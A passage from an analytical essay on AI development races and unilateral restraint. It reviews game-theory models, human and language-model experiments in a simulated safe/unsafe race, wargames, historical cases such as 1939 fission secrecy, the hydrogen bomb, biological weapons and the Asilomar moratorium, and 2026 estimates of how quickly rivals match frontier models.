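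In this long race, all developers earn more by being unsafe until the risk reaches 50%. When the risk is between 25% and 50%, they can end up more careful than is good for their earnings, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in that range. That advice depends heavily on leaving out the effects on everyone else.

### When others copy a few prominent developers

In that population, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on a network, where each one races against its neighbours and copies them. This model keeps only the two unconditional rules. The results barely change if everyone has the same number of neighbours, but unsafe work becomes much less common in short races if a few developers have very many neighbours and most have few.

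In this model, a developer's success is its total earnings from all its races. A well-connected developer, or hub, takes part in more races, so it can look very successful, and its neighbours copy it. Hubs lean towards safe work in short races and unsafe work in long ones.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some hubs, the best-connected developers, always act safely, regardless of payoff. In short races where safety would benefit everyone but would not spread on its own, this makes the other developers much safer. In long races, making only the largest hub safe, 0.1% of the population, is usually enough to make everyone safe.

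This result is unusually favourable to unilateral restraint, and it fits Glover's point that a prominent person's refusal counts for more. But it depends on hubs looking successful because they run more races. When the researchers divide each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the advantage of uneven networks almost disappears.

The leading AI companies also don't form this kind of network, because they all compete with each other, as in the original game. A leading company's example may have more influence on the many smaller firms that build on its work than on its main rivals.

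### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the game into an online experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 340 of them finished. Each person played a technology company racing against one anonymous competitor. In every round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time, then saw each other's choice.

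A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each round also paid points:

| | Competitor safe | Competitor unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

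The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe. Players who tied faced the same risk, but a player who lost faced none, however many unsafe choices they had made.

These are the expected earnings from some simple plans in a race of average length:

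| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe, against a safe player | Unsafe once and then safe, against a safe player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

If players had to be either safe or unsafe for the whole race, the 60% and 90% versions would be stag hunts. Against a player who is always safe, being always safe earns 59, and being always unsafe earns less. But players could switch at any time, and the last column shows how much a single unsafe choice was worth against someone who never responded. It put the player half a step ahead, which was enough to win the whole prize at little risk, so unconditional restraint was very easy to exploit in this game.

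From the second round on, players chose unsafe 56% of the time, both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum risk of 90%. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would play more safely. Players' appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

The figure was 64% in the 10% group. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Nationality did not significantly predict what people chose, but the comparison is weaker than one between groups recruited together.

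### How opponents treated a player who held back

The competitor's previous move predicted a player's choice much better. The odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the competitor chose unsafe as after the competitor chose safe. Given how often people chose unsafe overall, this means they did so roughly 67% of the time after an unsafe move and 46% of the time after a safe one.

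People were more likely to reply safely to a safe move, but nearly half of their replies to one were still unsafe. Half a step could decide who won the prize, so this effect would do little to help a player who intended to stay safe whatever happened.

The paper's title stresses falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. In the fullest version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen safe, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out what the player had done in the first round (*p* = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again. Unsafe choices also put people in the lead, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead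 or behind from the habits that led to that position.

If the estimates are right, a player who had just been safe was about as likely to turn to unsafe development when two steps behind a leader who had also just been safe as when level with a competitor who had just been unsafe. A two-step gap takes four rounds of unsafe play against a safe opponent to build, so the leader's safe example outweighed the temptation to catch up unless the gap was large. The desperate laggard in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe behaves similarly.

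The researchers had not planned these analyses, and they warn against inferring cause and effect from them. A safe move might have prompted the safe reply, or both players might have been responding to what had happened earlier in the race. Pairing people with a computer opponent that always plays safe would test more directly how they respond to restraint.

### Only the winner pays for a disaster

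This game differs most from the argument about careless rivals in who suffers. After a setback in the experiment, the winner loses everything and the loser's earnings are unaffected, whereas the reckless winner in the argument endangers everybody.

This makes losing attractive when the risk is high. If the maximum risk is 90% and the competitor is always unsafe, a player who is also unsafe will tie and can expect about 7 points. A player who starts safe and then copies the competitor stays half a step behind for the rest of the race, collects about 17 points, and faces no risk. Fernández Domingos and Han find that this is why conditional safety is the only equilibrium at 90% among the four rules they compare. The player does better by letting the reckless competitor win, contrary to the argument that a careful developer must go first.

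Making the setback destroy both players' earnings would not be enough to fix this, because the player who is behind has few points at stake. A player who is always safe against an always unsafe competitor earns about 5 points. If the competitor's 60% risk applied to both of them, that would fall to about 2.

Han and colleagues found the same thing in a version of their game in which one developer's disaster also destroys its rival's earnings. Sharing the damage did not change the thresholds in short races, but it helped unsafe work spread in long ones. With the numbers used above, conditionally safe developers needed a risk of 50%, up from 25%, to compete with unsafe ones. Developers in this game copy whoever has earned more, so they are less likely to copy a safe developer that lost its earnings in its rival's disaster.

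Players in the experiment could lose at most a few pounds of their own winnings, but a real catastrophe would also take away things that nobody had staked on the race, including people's lives. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would respond to that danger as the models with a shared hazard predict.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models each play the two-player game against copies of itself, with the same points, prize and risks. The table shows how often each model chose unsafe in the first five rounds. It also shows how much the opponent's last move helped predict the next choice, as a share of the total contribution from five pieces of information about the race.

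| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

The averages alone would be misleading because they don't measure how players respond to their opponents. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its opponent's last move. Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe far less often than people, though the opponent's last move affected its choices about as much as it affected theirs.

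Most of the models were also much more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four types. About half started aggressively and then tended to match what the other player did, 39% started cautiously, and the rest fell into two smaller groups. When the researchers matched the models to these types, 99% of GPT-5-nano's games fit the cautious type, while 77% to 83% of each Gemini model's games fit the aggressive type. A second method, which grouped games by their first five rounds, found eleven patterns. People's games included all eleven, while every game Claude Opus 5 played fell into two, both of which began with both players choosing the safe option.

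Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk. It chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its 33% average over the three levels suggests that it was safe at 60% as well. This pattern is very close to what two players would agree on if they could, since being unsafe together earns slightly more than being safe together at 10% and much less at 60% and 90%. Each copy's last move predicted the other's next because both were responding to the same risk level, so the 43% in the last column is not a sign of reciprocity.

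If earnings strongly determine which rules spread, the imitation model predicts a different switch, with 99% of choices unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. People's choices were far from this prediction. GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed with the risk level. The Gemini models gradually made fewer unsafe choices as the risk rose, but at 90% they still chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

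Because the models played against copies of themselves, a cautious model always had a cautious opponent. Claude Opus 5 could keep making safe choices when the risk was high without its opponent taking advantage of it. Matches between different models would be much closer to a race between a careful developer and a careless one. They would show whether GPT-5-nano stays cautious against Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and whether the Gemini model becomes more careful in response.

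It is also unclear how far the models' choices reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the table may well do better, but the researchers report no such test for them.

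The models were also very easy to steer. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the models' instructions to describe how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing this description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The caution of an AI system advising a company in a real race might therefore depend largely on its instructions.

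### Three or more competitors

Han and colleagues' theory predicts that adding competitors makes unsafe work harder to displace. Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players. These races used only the two OpenAI models, and each model again played against copies of itself.

| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | 16% | 27% | 22% |
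| GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. GPT-5.4-nano was much less safe in these races than in the two-player game, but the researchers did not run matching two-player races, so the difference could come from the new instructions.

The payoffs also changed, because the market benefit stayed at 4 points a round however many players shared it, while each safe player still gave up 1 point. If everyone is safe, each player earns 1 point a round with two players, a third of a point with three, and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. Adding players therefore made safety less profitable as well as making the race more crowded, and the results can't separate these two effects.

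Being behind affected GPT-5-nano's choices but had little effect on GPT-5.4-nano's, for which the description of the executive made far more difference. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. The order reversed when the instructions described a bolder executive. In the boldest versions, leaders chose unsafe 63% of the time and players in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because players who often choose unsafe end up in the lead.

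### Wargames

The players in these experiments had two buttons and no way to negotiate. In wargames, where teams act out a scenario, players can do much more. The best documented wargame about AI races is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) analyses it. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four or five hours. It can also be played online, but its creators find the in-person games more instructive.

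The wargames can end in very different ways, so they don't support the view that a race has only one possible outcome. They are also hard to use as evidence about restraint, because the outcome also depends on who plays, how the players get along, and what the designers assumed about the technology when they wrote the rules. In an experiment, researchers can change one number and leave everything else alone, as Fernández Domingos and Han did with the maximum risk.

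RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which China has launched a crash programme to build advanced AI and an American company asks the US government for support. Participants had to decide how the United States should respond. They often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they also debated bottlenecks holding the companies back.

That is the reaction to expect from someone who believes in the race. These participants had some doubts about what they were hearing, and they had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timetable were true and whether to trust what the American company said while it was asking for help. But the scenario gave them a rival that was already racing, so it can't show what they would have recommended if China had visibly held back.

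## Historical cases of restraint in dangerous technologies

The players in wargames and experiments faced invented rivals, but in four well-documented cases, scientists or governments with real rivals either held back a dangerous technology or argued over whether to do so. The cases are nuclear fission research in 1939 and 1940, the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950, biological weapons from 1969, and gene splicing in 1974 and 1975. In each case, it matters what anyone held back, what the rival was actually doing, and whether the restraint changed the rival's pace. The last depends on what would have happened without the restraint, which historians dispute.

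### Fission research, 1939–1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If the split also released neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilárd, by then in New York, had worried about a bomb based on such a reaction since 1933. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, that such bombs would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". Their letters show that this first approach was tentative. Nobody in America had agreed to anything yet, and Szilárd promised to send a cable if they did.

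No cable came for weeks. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot two days after Szilárd but didn't mention secrecy. In mid-March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what followed. The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing, and at Szilárd's urging they asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date but not print them, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to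 withhold its results.

Joliot refused, cabling that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported on neutrons seen in Washington. (Those neutrons came out some seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction.) *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, also attributes the refusal to one letter already in print. Weart gives further reasons. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years off. The French also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and they doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilárd that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

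The French team published again on 22 April, estimating three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart argues that this paper set off government-backed research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. If Weart is right, a friendly laboratory with no wish to arm anybody undercut the restraint of all the others.

The German dates cast some doubt on this. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports that the head of the German army's weapons research told his staff to collect everything on fission as soon as the March paper appeared. It dates the first official meeting of experts to 24 April, two days after the second paper. If this is right, Germany would probably have started even if Joliot had accepted Weisskopf's plan. Paul Harteck, one of the chemists who alerted the army, later explained that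 there had been no other support for scientific research in those days.

The second attempt at secrecy went better. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940, Szilárd withheld a paper on reactor design. He then asked Fermi to keep secret a new measurement showing how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi lost his temper, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilárd. By that summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had persuaded the journals to send him papers on fission, and a committee of physicists decided which ones to print. The government took no part. Szilárd had also suggested extra salary for young physicists who gave up a publication.

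The most famous of these secrets is the American measurement of how much carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which is carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In January 1941 two German physicists measured the absorption in the best German graphite and found it too high. Germany gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

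Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, make this much less likely. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data, in millibarns, a unit for how readily a material captures neutrons:

| Material | Neutron capture (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| Graphite in the first American reactor | 4.1 |
| Best German graphite | 7.7 |
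| Most that a reactor could tolerate, by a German wartime estimate | 7.8 |

German graphite contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons. The Americans solved this problem mostly by using an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke for steel. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany was sensible to give up on graphite.

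They don't discuss the American secrecy, but their evidence helps in judging its effect. If the Americans had published, the Germans would have learned that pure carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had already predicted this, and a colleague at Göttingen found the boron within months of the measurement. In its February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurity and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. An earlier warning might have started the search for better graphite before shortages became severe, so the secrecy may have helped, but it probably didn't decide whether Germany got a reactor.

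Something similar happened with a result that was not withheld, the discovery of element 93, which two physicists at Berkeley published in June 1940. It was the first step on the way to plutonium. A colleague of Heisenberg's had already thought of using a new element in a bomb, and the German army's 1942 review praised the prospect. But *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) found that nobody in the German project had done any work on it.

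### The belief that Germany was close

Szilárd and many others joined the American bomb project because they thought Germany was ahead. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never began a bomb project. The German uranium project employed fewer than a hundred people, while the American workforce peaked at about 125,000. The German project cost about 10 million marks over the whole war, roughly a thousandth of what the Americans spent. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, met the project's scientists in June 1942 and concluded that no bomb would be ready in time.

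Historians still argue over why the Germans did so little. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and de Klerk think they deliberately avoided success, even in building a reactor, to keep politicians from taking an interest. If so, this was unilateral restraint by the feared rival. But their evidence is mostly things the scientists failed to do, which a lack of money or curiosity would also explain. In the later paper, Popp and colleagues treat the motive as speculation.

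The Allies could have known more than they did. About 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in German journals during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, went through the journals for the first few years and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, saw a German paper that suggested ignorance of a crucial point, and warned that the ignorance might be faked. Secrecy also made Germany's work harder to judge. In April 1940 Szilárd had written to Joliot that Germany was reportedly suppressing publications on uranium and working in secret. The reports were true, but they fitted a small project as well as a large one.

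*Are you really in a race?* estimates that the Allies' mistaken belief that they were racing Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. It adds that the Soviets caught up in four years only because they could steal from the American project. One could object that this judgment relies on hindsight. Popp and colleagues concede that Germany might, with great luck, have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started in mid-1940, and insuring against a Nazi monopoly was reasonable at the time. It was much less reasonable by late 1944, when the Allies learned that Germany had given up. The project continued anyway, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos because of the news.

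American intelligence had also overestimated the Soviet bomber force before the missile build-up described earlier. From 1954 to 1957 it forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built more than 2,500 of its own. The Soviets had about 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never made more than 93. But American officials underestimated how soon the Soviets would have an atomic bomb, which they had thought was about a decade away.

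### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected it. Two months later the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. This weapon would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and might be a thousand times as powerful.

The eight advisers at the meeting, chaired by Oppenheimer, all opposed developing the hydrogen bomb and wanted more and better atomic bombs instead. In their report of 30 October 1949, six of them argued that nobody should ever build the weapon and that the United States could set an example by declining to. They wrote that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. The other two, Fermi and Isidor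 Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed asking other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. They thought that outsiders could detect a test without inspectors, so a country that broke the pledge would be caught before it had a usable weapon.

President Truman rejected the advice against developing the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. According to a State Department official's later account, he asked whether the Soviets could build one, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. Because the United States did not hold back, any claim about what restraint would have achieved is a guess.

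The Soviets were already working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's announcement. Their spies had sent home early American ideas, and in 1948 Andrei Sakharov joined a group in Moscow that was designing a bomb. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after the announcement, the Soviet government ordered the construction of that group's design. The timing suggests that the announcement sped up the Soviet work.

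The tests came in this order:

- In November 1952 the United States tested a two-stage device, the type that can be made almost as powerful as its designers like. It yielded about 10 megatons but was the size of a building.
- In August 1953 the Soviets tested Sakharov's simpler design, which yielded 0.4 megatons and would fit in an aircraft.
- In March 1954 the United States tested a two-stage weapon that could be made into a bomb for aircraft.
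- In November 1955 the Soviets dropped a two-stage bomb of their own.

Sakharov, who later became a dissident and had no reason to flatter Stalin, thought American restraint would have failed. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, from developing the hydrogen bomb. They would have seen an American halt as a trick or a weakness and exploited it as soon as they could.

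Herbert York was the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up in 1952 to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. He came to think that the advisers had been right. In *The Advisors* (1976), he imagined that the United States had waited until the Soviet test of August 1953 before starting serious work on the bomb. Even on his worst plausible assumptions, with the Soviets getting their two-stage bomb in November 1955 as they did, the Americans would have been behind only briefly, if at all. Meanwhile, they would have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a type that yielded half a megaton. By later estimates, the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons in 1953, and the Soviet Union had about 120.

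These two views can be reconciled, because Sakharov was describing what Stalin wanted, while York was estimating how much harm it could have done. York's argument would work even if Stalin showed no restraint in return, as long as the United States had a large enough lead to absorb the delay and a test would reveal Soviet progress. York thought that the United States had such a lead.

Two facts weaken Sakharov's argument. First, Stalin died in March 1953, before either country had a hydrogen bomb it could drop from an aircraft, and his successors might have reacted differently. Second, scientists in America found the idea that made two-stage weapons possible only in early 1951, after the 1949 design had proved unworkable, and with less effort they might have found it later. York expected that the Soviets would then have been slower too, because no American test would have shown them that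 such a weapon was possible. Soviet weapon designers have denied learning anything useful from the debris of the 1952 test, but they knew that the test had worked.

York's argument is weakest on politics, because he considered military strength but not panic. A president who had turned down the weapon and then watched the Soviets test one first would have been under enormous pressure. Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have been easier to defend because it made American restraint conditional. In 1952 a State Department panel, also chaired by Oppenheimer, suggested postponing the first test to seek an agreement against testing. McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary, later called this the missed chance to stop the hydrogen bomb. Truman's government never put either idea to the Soviets.

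### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. He asked for nothing in return. Since the country already had nuclear weapons, his advisers saw little use for germs, which act slowly and unpredictably. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from an American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans development and stockpiling but has no system of inspection, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

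The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. From 1973, much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who produced large quantities of smallpox and anthrax and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant plague. Western governments did not grasp the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

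After the United States ended its biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union expanded its own, with worse precautions. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. On the face of it, no case fits the argument about careless rivals better, but the Soviet programme dated back to the 1920s, so the Americans did not create it by stopping. The reasons for its expansion also don't suggest that an active American programme would have prevented it. The essay *Are you really in a race?* traces the expansion, at least in part, to a mistaken Soviet belief that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the treaty banning these weapons.

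The Americans may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, has argued that American intelligence used a double agent to suggest that the United States still had a secret biological programme. If so, one part of the government undermined the signal that another had sent. Soviet biologists also had a motive to believe the worst, because it could bring them funding. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent member of the Academy of Sciences, told the leadership that molecular biology could produce new weapons, and the field, which Stalin's favourites had nearly destroyed, received money as a result. Harteck had much the same motive when he approached the German army in 1939.

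It is unclear what the Soviet Union gained by cheating. It could not use a secret arsenal to deter or threaten anyone, and it already had nuclear weapons for that. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the fullest history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), but could find out little about how the military meant to use what the institutes made. The arsenal might have mattered in a world war, but without one, the program brought only great expense, an epidemic among Soviet citizens, and thousands of specialists whose skills caused widespread concern after 1991.

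The United States lost very little by stopping. American germ weapons would have been no defence against Soviet ones, and a second large programme would have been a second source of leaks and thefts. Even defensive research carries some of this risk. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a researcher at an army laboratory. The Soviet programme was a danger whether or not the United States stopped its own. There were no inspections, which might have let the Americans catch the Soviets and shown the Soviets that the Americans had really stopped.

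### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would splice in genes from animal viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had discussed the hazards at an international meeting. It took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, with some 150 people from more than a dozen countries. They replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the danger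 and still excluded the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976.

As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium. Several features made this easy:

- It covered a narrow set of experiments, and everything else could go on.
- It had an end in sight. A laboratory that waited lost about seven months, and so did its competitors.
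- Few laboratories had the skills and materials. Stanley Cohen at Stanford supplied one of the main tools, a small ring of DNA that carries new genes into bacteria, and asked for promises about its use before sending it out.
- Biologists in this field knew each other, depended on a few public funders and wanted to publish. A breach would have been hard to hide and useless if hidden.
- There was hardly any business to lose. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, dates from 1976.

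Szilárd's plan in 1939 also involved a handful of laboratories that knew each other. But he asked them to withhold their results for as long as the danger lasted, and they won credit and money by publishing. Berg's group asked for a pause of a few months on certain experiments, in a public letter signed by well-known scientists. Szilárd's plan had reached Paris privately, and the French doubted that every laboratory would follow two refugees.

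Compliance weakened once there was more to gain. In 1977 a San Francisco group that was racing others to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The group destroyed the results and repeated the work within the rules, but the press reported the episode. By then some of the scientists who had called for caution thought the danger had been exaggerated, and from 1978 the government relaxed its guidelines. The moratorium was therefore never tested by a long delay, a lucrative market or clear evidence of harm.

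Restraint in genetic engineering held only among scientists whose work others could see. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was setting up Biopreparat to use the new techniques for weapons.

### What separates the cases

| | Those who had to agree | Could they check on each other? | Military value | Professional norms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, spring 1939 | A few laboratories in four countries | Only when somebody published | Suspected, but thought distant | Favoured publishing | Collapsed within days |
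| Fission, 1940 | American physicists and editors | Yes, through the journals | Urgent | Favoured keeping results from Germany | Held, with a leak |
| Hydrogen bomb | Two governments | Tests yes, design work no | High | None shared between the two sides | Truman rejected it |
| Biological weapons | Mainly two governments | No | Low for a nuclear power | A treaty without inspections | One side stopped, the other expanded |
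| Recombinant DNA | A few dozen laboratories | Largely | None that most participants saw | Favoured caution and openness | Held for as long as planned |

Having few participants seems to help, but it is not enough, since restraint failed for both the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons, where two governments mattered most. The ease of detecting a breach better distinguishes the successes from the failures. The arrangements that held were ones in which a breach would soon have been discovered. The worst failure was in biological weapons, where each side had little evidence to correct its beliefs about the other.

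Military value made governments unwilling to hold back, but it also led Fermi and the American editors to accept secrecy in 1940, after they had resisted it in peacetime. That secrecy kept information from an enemy but did not slow the technology down, and the same physicists went on to build the bomb as fast as they could. The 1974 moratorium is the only one of these cases in which all the known competitors stopped the work itself.

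The rivals in these cases also responded less to their opponents' actions than people on either side of the argument tend to assume. Germany did not use the opportunity that a published paper gave it, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after the United States had stopped its own. Both countries' decisions depended more on budgets, ambitious scientists and beliefs about the enemy than on what the enemy was actually doing.

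Four cases are too few to establish how often restraint works. Three of them are famous because they led to a weapon or a secret programme, whereas technologies that everyone left alone leave few documents and attract few historians. The conditions in the table also tend to occur together. The recombinant DNA moratorium had few participants, good visibility, little military value and strong norms, so nobody can tell from it which of these mattered most. Much of the evidence for the two Soviet cases comes from memoirs and defectors, because many of the archives are still closed.

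## What followed when AI developers held back, 2019 to 2026

Historians needed decades to find out what the German and Soviet weapons programmes had been doing. It is much easier to see when an AI company matches something that a rival held back, because companies release new models every few weeks and outsiders test them within days. But companies also match models that nobody held back, so judging whether restraint changed anything requires knowing how long a lead usually lasts.

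### How long a lead normally lasts

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The table uses that rate to convert gaps in points into gaps in months, for scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Score | Months behind GPT-5.5 |
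|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April | 158.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 February | 156.6 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April | 156.2 | 1.7 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April | 155.1 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 20 April | 151.6 | 5.7 |

The margins of error are wide enough that any of the four American companies might have been in front. GPT-5.5's true score, for example, could be anywhere from 155 to 166. On these figures, the four companies were within about three months of each other.

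Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it, change it and run it privately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open models about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. The May gap was 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. The four- and seven-month figures differ because companies release models at irregular intervals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that one can measure the lag from the closed model just above the lagging model, from the one just below it, or from a line drawn through all the closed models. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost half.

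Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of only 2.7%, but that is a difference in test scores, and a small difference in scores can represent a lot of time. For example, Kimi K2.6's index score is only 4% below GPT-5.5's, a gap that represents nearly six months of progress.

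Most of the restraint in 2026 concerned hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of open-weight models in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months in 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), followers catch up by rebuilding the leader's ideas from public information, hiring its staff, or training their own models on its model's answers. Learning that something can be done also prompts others to try. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using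 several times less computing power. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers. One of them may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, and about 4 billion can be enough to pass on a model's reasoning skills.

Keeping a model in-house stops rivals from training on its answers, but it does little to stop ideas and staff from reaching them. A rival also needs computing power and time for its own training run. A company that holds something back can therefore expect another leading American company to match it within about three months, and an open-weight model to match it within four to seven months, even if its restraint influences no one.

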